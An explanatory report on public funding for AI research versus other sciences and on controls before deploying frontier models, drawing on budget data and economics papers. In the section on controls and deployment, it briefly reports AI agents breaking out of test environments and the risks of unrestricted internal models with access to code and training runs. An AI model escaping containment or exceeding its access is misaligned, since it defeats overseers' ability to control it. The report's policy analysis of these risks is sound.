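# Public funding for AI research, and controls before deployment

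## What the two questions ask

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often make two claims together. One is that governments should spend more on AI research than on other sciences. The other is that developers should have to have proven controls on powerful AI systems before deploying them.

The first claim bears on how a finance ministry or research council divides its budget, and the second on the conditions a legislature or regulator sets for a company to run a system. Both claims are vaguer than they sound, because they depend on what the speaker counts as AI research, "more", a powerful system and putting a system to use.

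### Three kinds of AI research

Public funding means money that governments spend on research, through grants, public laboratories, computing facilities or contracts. It can pay for several different kinds of AI work. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them more reliable, easier to understand and less likely to cause serious harm. AI for science uses AI as a tool in another field, such as biology or weather forecasting.

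In American proposals, "AI research" has meant all of these. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, published *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a plan for basic and applied research on AI and for new uses of AI in other fields. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion promised by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in July 2026 is for AI for science alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy* proposes funding safety research, with extra money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, to better assess the risks of AI models.

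Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may want much more of the last kind and none of the first. But the two kinds overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research and also makes the model a better product.

### Three senses of "more"

Spending on AI can be larger than spending on other sciences, grow faster, or have priority for the next dollar. The example of an invented country with four fields of research shows how one of these can be true without the others. The sums are in millions.

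| Field | This year | Next year | New money | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 500 | 530 | 30 | 6% |
| Physics | 250 | 255 | 5 | 2% |
| Earth sciences | 200 | 205 | 5 | 2.5% |
| AI | 50 | 70 | 20 | 40% |

Funding for AI is growing far faster than anything else in the table, but it is still less than a seventh of medicine's total, and medicine also receives more of the new money. If both fields kept growing at these rates, AI would take nine years to overtake medicine.

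Giving AI first call on research funding makes a difference only when money is short. Suppose the country adds 20 million instead of 60 million. If AI has first call, it gets its full 20 million and the other fields get no increase. If the country adds nothing, AI's 20 million has to come out of medicine, physics or earth sciences.

In Britain, targeted public funding for AI is growing fast from a small base. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, plans to increase its targeted AI programme from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, according to its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Over the same period, the matching programme for life sciences falls from £286 million to £234 million, and AI overtakes it in 2028–29. Yet all the targeted AI money, including support for companies, comes to £1.58 billion, or about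 4 per cent of UKRI's four-year budget of £38.6 billion. These comparisons are rough because AI and life sciences also draw on general funds that UKRI does not sort by sector.

The NSCAI plan was bolder, but it too was mainly about growth. The commission wanted Congress to double non-defence AI research funding every year, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. That would only have brought it near federal spending on biomedical research. The commission also wanted the government to spend at least 1 per cent of national income on research of all kinds, so AI funding would have grown fastest within a growing research budget. Three years later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank, complained that federal spending on AI research was still far short of $32 billion.

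The White House's $5 billion looks more like a first claim on federal science funding. Kovac reported that Kratsios told a committee of Congress that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027, and that the AI money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. In the same week, *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026) described a wider White House overhaul of research funding, which officials presented as an answer to China's scientific advance.

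### Four terms from economics

Which of these senses a speaker has in mind decides what evidence the speaker needs, and economists have terms for the differences.

The *marginal return* on spending is the benefit from the next unit spent, as distinct from the average benefit of all the spending so far. The first smoke alarm in a house may save a life, but the tenth adds almost nothing, even though the ten together are worth far more than they cost. Similarly, a field can have an excellent record and still be a poor use of the next dollar, so past success in AI is weak support for giving AI priority for funding.

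A *spillover* is a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it. Someone who puts a lamp over their front door also lights the pavement for passers-by. Research has spillovers when other people use the results without paying, and this is the usual reason for thinking that companies left to themselves will do too little research.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best thing that the same money or people could have done instead. If someone paints a fence on Saturday instead of going for a walk, the walk is part of the opportunity cost. A flat research budget makes this cost easy to see. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, looked at the NSF's research account, which stood at $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. Funding for the directorate for technology and partnerships rose 46 per cent, while funding for six older directorates, including biology and the social sciences, fell 16 per cent.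 The technology directorate's budget is not an AI budget, and its gain equals only about a third of what the older directorates lost, so it cannot account for the whole loss.

*Crowding out* happens when public spending replaces private spending or bids up salaries, so that total research rises by less than the sum spent. A town that offers free loft insulation will pay partly for work that householders had already planned, and if the local fitters are busy, it will also push up their prices. The number of insulated lofts then rises by less than the number the town paid for. The economist Scott Wallsten raises a worry of this sort in the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*. Technology companies were on course to spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025, and Wallsten could not see why the government needed to add more.

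### Powerful systems

The claim about controls covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI systems among the most capable in existence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by the many purposes it can serve. A program that only detects tumours is therefore not a frontier model, even if it does so better than any doctor. Capability is judged relative to other existing systems, so a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear.

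*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans", a stricter standard than matching them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI is "not a super useful term". Both remarks appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting in Washington in September 2025. One speaker there defined AGI as a system that could do the work of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another defined it as a system that can speed up AI research itself. A system could meet one of these two definitions years before it met the other.

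This is a problem for any rule specific to AGI, because a developer could always dispute that its system qualified. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments could instead set thresholds based on what a system can do, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision.

### Controls and deployment

A *prior control* is a test, safeguard, approval or prohibition that a developer must satisfy before deploying a system. The main alternative is *liability after harm*, which makes developers pay for damage once it has happened. For cars, a driving test is a prior control and court-awarded damages after a crash are a form of liability. Most countries use both. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group focused on large-scale risks from technology, wanted both for AI, through a federal authority to evaluate and regulate advanced systems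 and rules on strict liability. The word "proven" adds a standard of evidence. A developer's own test results might meet a weak standard, but a strong one would require independent confirmation.

*Deployment* is putting a system to use, whether inside the company that built it, with selected customers or with the public. Many writers and legislators use the word more narrowly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) it means releasing a system as a model, an application or a service. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define it as making a frontier model available to a third party, and a bill in the US Congress limits it to access "outside the custody of the developer".

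The narrow definitions leave out companies' internal use of the systems they build. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has access, possibly for months before release. A system may also be more dangerous during that period. Kwon and Casper explain that staff often use versions that will comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Outside customers don't get these versions or this access. Under the federal bill, a company could use such a system internally for years without breaching the ban on non-compliant deployment.

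The state laws cover internal use through separate requirements. Large developers must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks of internal use every quarter, and must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. The European Union's AI Act seems to go further, since it applies to systems that a company supplies for its own use, and Kwon and Casper read this as covering most internal deployment.

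Even with a better definition, a rule about what must happen "before deployment" may have no obvious date to apply from, because a company can move a model from experiment to daily reliance in small steps. Some dangers also arise earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to AI agents that have broken out of test environments, and a check at release would come too late for those. The committee therefore treats weak controls on internal use, training and containment as one gap in British law, and the lack of safety evidence before release as another.

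### Four pairs of answers

A person can answer yes to both questions, no to both, or yes to only one without contradiction.

Two governments currently support more public funding for AI research but oppose compulsory controls before deployment. Britain is raising its AI research budget faster than most others, so its plans fit "more" funding only in the sense of growth. In December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of advanced models. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his argument that adopting British rules alone could restrict access to overseas technology. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

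The White House has taken a similar approach. Alongside its $5 billion for AI in science, it signed an accord with the heads of AI companies in September 2026. The accord's standards are all voluntary and include independent audits, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the safety part of the accord as "police yourselves".

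The Federation of American Scientists comes close to answering yes to both questions. Its policy ideas include the new money for risk measurement and a compulsory risk assessment before the launch of any frontier system, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. However, the Federation is supporting more safety research, not placing AI as a whole above other sciences. The distinction matters to anyone who holds both views, because public money for safety research can pay for the tests that controls before deployment depend on, while money for capability research brings forward the systems those controls are meant to hold back.

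Answering no on funding and yes on controls is just as consistent, and different advocates argue for each answer. Wallsten argues in an essay for the Technology Policy Institute that public money should fill the gaps companies leave, and should not come at the expense of other fields, since AI itself grew partly out of psychology and economics. The Future of Life Institute argues for a federal regulator, and its argument does not depend on the size of the AI research budget.

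Someone who says no to both questions would think that industry already pays for enough AI research and that the courts can deal with harm when it occurs. Wallsten's essay does not discuss controls, so it is not an example of this position.

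## What governments spend on AI and on other sciences

The United States government spends about 2 per cent of its research money on AI, far less than it spends on medical research. Up to 2025, AI spending was growing while total research spending was falling. The White House wants to protect AI more than other fields when money is short. Congress has the final say, and so far it has refused most of the cuts the White House wants to make to those other fields.

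### The American total

The fullest official count is in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of the federal programme that coordinates computing research. For fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), agencies reported $2.36 billion for programmes mainly about AI and another $1.83 billion for the AI portion of other computing programmes, such as data management and robotics. The total is about $4.2 billion, of which roughly $3.3 billion was outside the defence department.

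Federal funding for all research and development was about $192 billion in the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). Most of that money goes to defence and medicine. In the president's request for 2026, the defence department had 62 per cent of the total and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, 15 per cent.

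Federal spending on AI research rose about 7 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from $3.9 billion to $4.2 billion, according to NITRD. Total federal research spending fell 5 per cent over the same period, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Energy accounted for more than half of the AI increase, while AI spending at NIH barely changed.

These totals are less reliable than they look. NIH reports nearly $1 billion a year as the AI portion of its other computing programmes, close to a quarter of the federal AI total. In 2024, 2025 and the request for 2026, that portion was 40 per cent of its data-management programme and 38 per cent of its programme on how people interact with computers. Such steady percentages suggest that NIH applies a formula instead of counting projects one by one. If the true portion were half as large, the federal AI total would drop by almost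 $500 million, more than it rose between 2024 and 2025.

### Agency by agency

Each year the president asks Congress for money for each agency, and Congress then passes its own budget. The table compares what Congress enacted for fiscal 2026 with what the White House requested for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The figures for NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The energy figures come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* gives the NIH request and the size of the cut, which together imply the 2026 figure. *Applied AI and Quantum Funding Holds Firm in FY2027 Amid Science Cuts* (Griffin, 2026) gives only the percentage for space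 science. The last column adds up the two parts of NITRD's count for 2025. Its energy figure covers the whole department except the nuclear weapons agency, and its NASA figure covers all of NASA.

| Agency ($ millions) | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change | AI research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | about 47,000 | 41,000 | −13% | 1,265 |
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,963 | −55% | 890 |
| Energy (Office of Science) | 8,400 | 7,139 | −15% | 560 |
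| NASA science | – | – | −47% | 22 |
| NIST | 1,847 | 854 | −54% | 56 |

NIH spends more on AI than any other agency in the table, but AI makes up less than 3 per cent of its budget, compared with about a tenth at NSF. The fall at NIST is less drastic than it looks, because about $660 million of its 2026 funding was for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress.

Medicine gets far more public funding than AI, but AI already gets more than some other fields. The federal AI total for 2025 is well above the $2.7 billion that Congress gave the Energy Department in 2026 for basic energy sciences, its programme of research on materials and chemistry. Whether AI gets less than "other sciences" therefore depends on which sciences are being compared.

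### Why a priority can shrink

In September 2025 the White House told agencies which research to favour in their 2027 budgets, and Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing headed the list. Seven months later, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's spending on AI by about a third. The foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts this spending at $655 million, down from $965 million in 2025, and gives no AI figure for 2026.

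The explanation is that everything else at NSF would shrink faster. The agency's regular budget would fall by 55 per cent over the same two years, so AI's share of it would rise from 11 to 17 per cent. The AI line would then be bigger than the budget of any single NSF directorate, the divisions that fund fields such as biology and engineering. (The AI line and the directorates overlap, since the directorates pay for much of the AI work.)

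The Energy Department's request would cut funding for advanced scientific computing by 1 per cent and for biological and environmental research by 54 per cent. According to the House Science Committee's briefing, funding for NIST's AI work would grow from $56 million to $73 million, mostly to expand a centre that evaluates AI models. NIST's quantum work would lose $28 million and its biotechnology work $19 million.

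The White House is treating AI as a priority mainly by protecting it from the worst of the cuts, rather than by funding it first. NSF could have kept its AI spending at $965 million within the smaller budget by giving AI about a quarter of the total, but the White House did not propose this. Quantum research, which is also a top priority, would lose 37 per cent of its NSF funding.

Federal officials gave a different explanation for a similar gap a year earlier. The 2026 request for AI research across all agencies was $2.8 billion, a third below the 2025 figure. In its supplement, NITRD attributed most of the drop in computing research to efficiency savings and to the fact that agencies usually spend more than they request in high-priority areas, because they receive more good proposals than they planned for.

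Some evidence supports the second cause. NITRD's website lists the original AI request for 2025 as $3.3 billion, and the later estimate of spending was $4.2 billion. But extra proposals cannot explain a plan to cut NSF's whole budget by more than half.

### What Congress has done

Presidents' requests have been a poor guide to what NSF gets. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes in *Innovation Lightbulb* that Congress kept funding for most science agencies fairly stable that year.

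The House and Senate bills for 2027 also differ from the request and from each other. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that senators proposed small increases for NSF and NASA's science programmes in November, while House members had backed cuts of 20 and 17 per cent respectively. The House cut would leave NSF about $7 billion. The Senate figure is $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which also lists $1.1 billion for NIST. The committee's summary includes AI among the fields this money should support but does not set a sum for it.

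Congress had not passed a final 2027 budget for these agencies by 8 December 2026. They were running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee introduced another stopgap, lasting until 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The bill has full-year budgets only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' affairs (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). If it passes, the science agencies will go almost half of the fiscal year without a settled budget.

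Even an enacted budget does not guarantee that researchers receive the money. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants the government was holding up and large gaps between planned and actual spending for 2026. Kovac reported that Kratsios said he was unaware of the details.

### The Genesis Mission

The $5 billion that Kratsios promised at that hearing is for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission and is building a platform to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems. The official goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

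Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that the $5 billion in commitments covers 278 projects. This is more than the government's total for AI research in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The pledge is for AI for science and includes datasets and research facilities as well as research awards.

The money comes out of existing agency budgets, so some of it may be relabeled funding for work that agencies would have supported anyway. In its request, NSF describes its support for Genesis as part of its planned spending. Congress did provide some money for closely related work in a July 2025 budget law. The law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems and gave the department's nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI in national security.

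Awards have come in smaller amounts. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $159 million for a second phase of Genesis projects (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil rejects reports that the department's science office is diverting research funds to the mission, but his denial covers only that office and not the whole $5 billion (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

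### The 32 billion dollar target

The National Security Commission on AI set a target of $32 billion for federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2026. Agencies spent about $3.3 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of that target and about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's plan implied for 2025. There is no official total for fiscal 2026 yet.

Congress is unlikely to have closed the gap in 2026. It kept funding for most science agencies roughly level, and the White House had asked for only about $2.2 billion for non-defence AI research.

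*AI Startups Raised $242 Billion in One Quarter* (Griffin, 2026) also compares the recommended $32 billion with the $3.3 billion spent and treats the difference as a funding gap. The difference is a shortage only if $32 billion was the right amount, and nobody can tell from its size what the other $29 billion would have achieved.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain is the clearest case of a government favouring AI over other sciences to promote economic growth, although its targeted AI programme is still a small part of its research budget.

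The European Commission says it plans to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which pays for computing and helps businesses and public bodies adopt new technology. Horizon Europe alone is worth about €13 billion a year, so AI accounts for less than a tenth of the two programmes' combined budget. These programmes are only part of public research spending in the EU, most of which comes from national governments.

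China publishes no total for AI research spending comparable to NITRD's. In its 2024 paper, the SCSP says the Chinese government is raising public research spending, subsidizing computing power and giving companies data to train models, but it gives no amounts. A total would be hard to calculate because subsidized computing can support a university experiment or a company's ordinary business. Claims that the United States must match China's public spending on AI research therefore rest on estimates, and anyone making such a claim should say what the estimate includes.

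### Private money and the problem of definitions

Private spending on AI is far larger. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies planned to spend up to about $740 billion. That upper figure is more than 170 times what the US government spent on AI research in 2025, and nearly four times what it spent on all research and development.

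Griffin also counts $242 billion that investors put into AI startups in the first three months of 2026, including $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Adding this to the capital spending could count some money twice, because startups may use what they raise to rent computers from Microsoft or Amazon, whose own budgets already include the cost of those computers.

Nearly all of the $740 billion is for infrastructure, which is not the same as research. The money pays for land, buildings, chips and power equipment, and in Amazon's case also warehouses. Companies use many of their AI data centres to serve customers. The US government's accounting rules, which the Congressional Research Service sets out, have separate categories for the conduct of research, research equipment and research facilities. Chips that a company buys to answer customers' questions fit none of these categories,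 but the same chips might count as research equipment if the company bought them to test new ways of training models.

Public figures have the same weakness. In 2025 federal agencies spent $1.9 billion on high-capability computing infrastructure and its applications, but NITRD counted only $230 million of this as AI research. Counting all of it would raise the federal AI total by about 40 per cent without funding any more experiments.

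Some government spending on AI is not for research. The White House's 2027 budget request includes $130 million for automation and AI to modernize the handling of veterans' benefits, according to GovExec (2026). This money could be included in a total for public AI spending, but it should not be counted as research funding.

Even careful counts of AI spending can differ. NSF's budget request lists its AI spending for 2025 as $965 million, while the NITRD supplement lists it as $890 million. The $75 million difference is small compared with the private figures, but it is about a quarter of the cut that the White House proposed for AI at NSF.

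The most useful comparison would be between public and private spending on research. The companies' capital budgets do not provide it, because they combine the cost of research with the much larger cost of selling existing products.

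## Would AI research be underfunded without public money?

Some AI research would probably be underfunded without public money, because it mostly benefits people other than the companies that would pay for it, which gives them little reason to do so. But the best evidence on the returns to research covers science as a whole, so it is little help in deciding whether AI should get priority over other fields.

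### The standard argument

The usual economic case for giving AI more public money than other fields has five steps.

1. Research has spillovers.
2. A company pays for research only as long as its own return covers the cost.
3. Society therefore gets less research than would be worth paying for.
4. AI research has unusually large spillovers.
5. AI therefore deserves more public money than other fields.

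Three invented projects show where this works and where it breaks down. Each costs $10 million, and the gains are in millions.

| Project | Company's gain | Other people's gain | Would the company pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper way to train models | 9 | 15 | No |
| Better chatbot | 12 | 30 | Yes |
| Public test for dangerous errors | 1 | 20 | No |

The company turns down the cheaper training method because it would lose $1 million, a private return of minus 10 per cent. Yet the total benefit would be $24 million, a social return of 140 per cent. A grant of slightly over $1 million would be enough to reverse the company's decision.

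The chatbot has the largest spillover in the table, but a grant for it would achieve nothing, because the company will build it anyway. Large spillovers therefore justify a subsidy only if companies would not do the research without help. In practice, a research council can't see these figures, and any company that wants a grant will say that its project needs one.

### What research returns on average

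Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return on all American research, public and private. They imagined the country stopping research for one year, then resuming it. The country would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of national income, but income per person, which normally grows by about 1.8 per cent a year, would stay a year behind permanently.

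To compare a cost now with losses far in the future, Jones and Summers discounted the future by 5 per cent a year. At that rate, losing 1.8 per cent of income every year is as bad as losing 36 per cent of one year's income today (0.018 ÷ 0.05). Dividing this by the cost of the research gives the benefit per dollar:

(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

A dollar of research therefore produces about $13 in benefits. The calculation includes failed projects, whose costs are part of the 2.7 per cent, and any gains that one company makes at another's expense cancel out.

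The $13 figure is probably too high, because it attributes all growth to research and assumes that the benefits arrive at once. With a delay of 20 years, it falls to $4.90. If new ideas bring benefits only once companies have invested in new equipment, it falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. The correction for equipment seems especially relevant to AI, which needs many chips and data centres. On the other hand, growth figures leave out most improvements in health. Jones and Summers conservatively estimate about $5 per dollar.

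These are average returns, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the marginal return. Jones and Summers estimate it at $3.70 to $11.40, compared with the average of $13.30. The estimate depends on how much work additional researchers duplicate and how much old discoveries help with new ones.

Another limit, which Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, is that the calculation combines public and private research, so it cannot show whether government money does better or worse than average.

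### What government research returns

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied government money on its own. They picked out major changes in the budgets that Congress had passed for five large research agencies since the Second World War, choosing changes that were hard to foresee and had no obvious link to other causes of growth. They then tracked business productivity after those changes.

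Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity rose slowly after an increase in non-defence research, and that the effect was clear only after 8 to 15 years. In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, they estimate the return at 140 to 210 per cent.

A rough calculation explains the high figure. Adding 1 per cent to the country's stock of non-defence government research raises output by an estimated 0.06 per cent. That stock has averaged 3.9 per cent of national income, so 1 per cent of it costs about 0.039 per cent of income. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, or a return of 150 per cent.

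The results for defence research were inconclusive. Secrecy may be one reason, since other people cannot build on classified work. Another possible reason is that more of the money goes on developing products than on basic research.

Both papers are good evidence that the United States spends too little on research, but neither ranks AI above other fields. Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research have the highest returns, and Fieldhouse and Mertens say their method cannot separate the effects of individual programmes. NASA received most of the extra non-defence money in their data, followed by the National Institutes of Health. If these results were used to rank fields, they would support funding for space and medicine, which the White House wants to cut, more strongly than funding for AI.

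Jones and Summers also think the next dollar of research funding may do about as well as the average dollar, partly because nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed. In one study they cite, a venture capital firm's first scores for startups barely predicted later returns. If success is that hard to predict, it is also hard to know that AI research will yield more than chemistry research, which counts against ranking fields at all.

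### Are AI's spillovers unusually large?

AI research would plausibly be underfunded without public money, though there is no figure for the shortfall. A better way to train a neural network can end up in banks, hospitals and factories that never paid its inventor. Jones and Summers list machine learning with electricity and the computer as innovations whose effects spread unusually widely. They also explain that this makes the returns very hard to measure, because nobody can list all the uses.

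It is also hard to say which field deserves the credit. In his essay for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten traces a method that lets neural networks learn from their errors to Paul Werbos, who was doing economic research at Harvard with money from the Pentagon's research agency. A funder seeking similar discoveries might not have picked a project labelled AI.

Spillovers can also be harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind both leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Both were commercial successes, but they harmed other people through lead poisoning and damage to the ozone layer. If AI causes serious accidents or helps criminals, those harms reduce its social return. They would weaken the case for capability research and strengthen the case for safety research.

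Four American companies planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, which makes it more likely that a grant will pay for something a company would have done anyway. The spending does not show that AI lacks spillovers, since a company could spend heavily and still turn down the cheaper training method.

Companies can also invest too much. According to Jones and Summers, this can happen when a company profits mainly by taking customers from its rivals, or when several companies pay separately for the same discovery. If five companies each train a similar model to win each other's customers, they may spend more than the extra models are worth to society.

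### Where the money goes if researchers are scarce

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers on $200,000 each, and a government raises the laboratory's salary budget by 10 per cent. If there is nobody new to hire, the same 100 people earn $220,000 each and do the same research.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that federal research money raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially defence-related specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Wages rose because most research spending is on salaries and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay their scientists more, so they did less research.

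Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*. They studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, along with individual French companies. Military research budgets often change for political reasons, as they did after the attacks of September 2001, and some industries depend on them far more than others. This let the economists separate the effect of public money from that of an industry's own prospects.

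"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10 per cent more public research money led to 4.3 per cent more private research spending. In American aerospace, about $3 billion of defence research in 2002 led companies to spend an estimated $1.6 billion more on research themselves. Companies employed more research staff, and wages rose only a little.

The two findings can both be right, because the effect depends on how easily people can move into a field. Neither paper covers the current AI boom, in which universities and public laboratories compete for staff with some of the richest companies. When researchers move into AI, some of them leave other fields. Moretti and his colleagues think their result may partly reflect people moving between industries, which would mean that some industries gained staff that others lost.

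The effect of public funding also depends on whether it subsidizes the supply of researchers or the demand for them, a choice Romer (2001) discusses in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* Grants for AI projects raise demand for people who already have the skills, while places for doctoral students increase the supply, although this takes years. If Goolsbee's result holds for AI, training is the better use of public money.

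### Do markets put too much into fashionable fields?

The standard argument for public funding is that markets produce too little research. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that markets also divide researchers badly between fields, putting too many in the most rewarding ones.

In a hypothetical case, there are two researchers and two unsolved problems, one in AI worth $100 million and one in soil science worth $60 million. One researcher working on either problem has a 40 per cent chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have only a 60 per cent chance, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

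If the two researchers split up, the expected benefit is $40 million from AI plus $24 million from soil science, or $64 million. If both work on AI, it is $60 million. But each would expect half of that, $30 million, which is more than the $24 million from working alone in soil science. Both therefore choose AI, and society loses an expected $4 million. The second researcher is drawn to AI partly by the chance of finding the answer before the first.

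This happens even when the winner receives the full value of the discovery, so stronger patents would not fix it. In the simplest version of their model, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation of researchers would produce up to about 20 per cent more value than the market's. They expect bigger losses when researchers can move on to new problems. They suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research, which is nearly the opposite of prioritizing AI.

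However, their model assumes that innovators capture the same share of the benefits in every field. If AI companies capture a much smaller share than drug companies do, AI could still have too little research even though it is fashionable. The disagreement therefore depends on how AI's spillovers compare with those of other fields, which none of these papers measures.

Gans offers another reason to concentrate research. He models two competing versions of a new technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Spreading scientists across both gives society an alternative if one is harmful. But it can be better to put more scientists on the leading version, so that it becomes useful enough to be worth having even if it does harm.

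That result depends on how bad the harm could be. In Gans's main model, the benefits of two successful advances always match or exceed the harm. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would reject that assumption. The result also concerns rival versions of one technology, so it gives no reason to prefer AI to medicine.

### What companies leave undone

The best reply to these objections is that companies neglect certain kinds of AI research however much they spend in total. Even Wallsten wants public money to fill such gaps.

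Open methods are one example, because a company that publishes a better way to train or inspect a model also gives it to its competitors. Companies do publish some methods and give away some models, but they choose which ones and can stop at any time.

Independent evaluation is another. A developer can test its own model thoroughly, but only an outside tester can provide an independent opinion, and that tester will struggle to sell results that everyone can read for free. The public test in the table has this problem, so a government would have to pay about $9 million of its $10 million cost. The test would still be worth doing, because its total benefit is $21 million.

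Programmes of this kind are cheap by the industry's standards. The White House requested $73 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is about 0.01 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend. But money alone is not enough, because an evaluator also needs access to the model.

Universities also have trouble paying for computing power. Academics who want to study the largest models often have to join a company or use smaller models instead, so fewer outsiders can check companies' claims. Governments can help by sharing public computers. The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource for this purpose in 2024, and the European Union has a public-private computing partnership called EuroHPC.

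More computing capacity is not always worth the money. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, said that the EU needed to think harder about what extra capacity would achieve, and should first make better use of EuroHPC, its supercomputing partnership. Koski has an interest in this because CSC hosts one of EuroHPC's supercomputers, but it is fair to ask what extra capacity would achieve in any such programme.

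These gaps are good reasons to fund particular kinds of AI research, but weaker reasons to prioritize AI over other sciences, which also have neglected research.

### National advantage

A government may want its own country to be ahead in AI even if the world has plenty of AI research. This separate argument for public funding is popular in Europe. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a strategy from a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030.

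This argument is hard to reconcile with the one from spillovers. Moretti and his colleagues found that public research money in one country also increases private research in the same industry abroad. More public money for chemical research in the United States, for example, leads to more private chemical research in Germany. If AI works the same way, a country can benefit from research that others paid for, and its rivals will benefit from the research it funds. That gives countries a good reason to share the cost rather than try to outspend each other.

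A government could keep its results secret, but then its own companies could not build on them either. This may be one reason Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear return on defence research.

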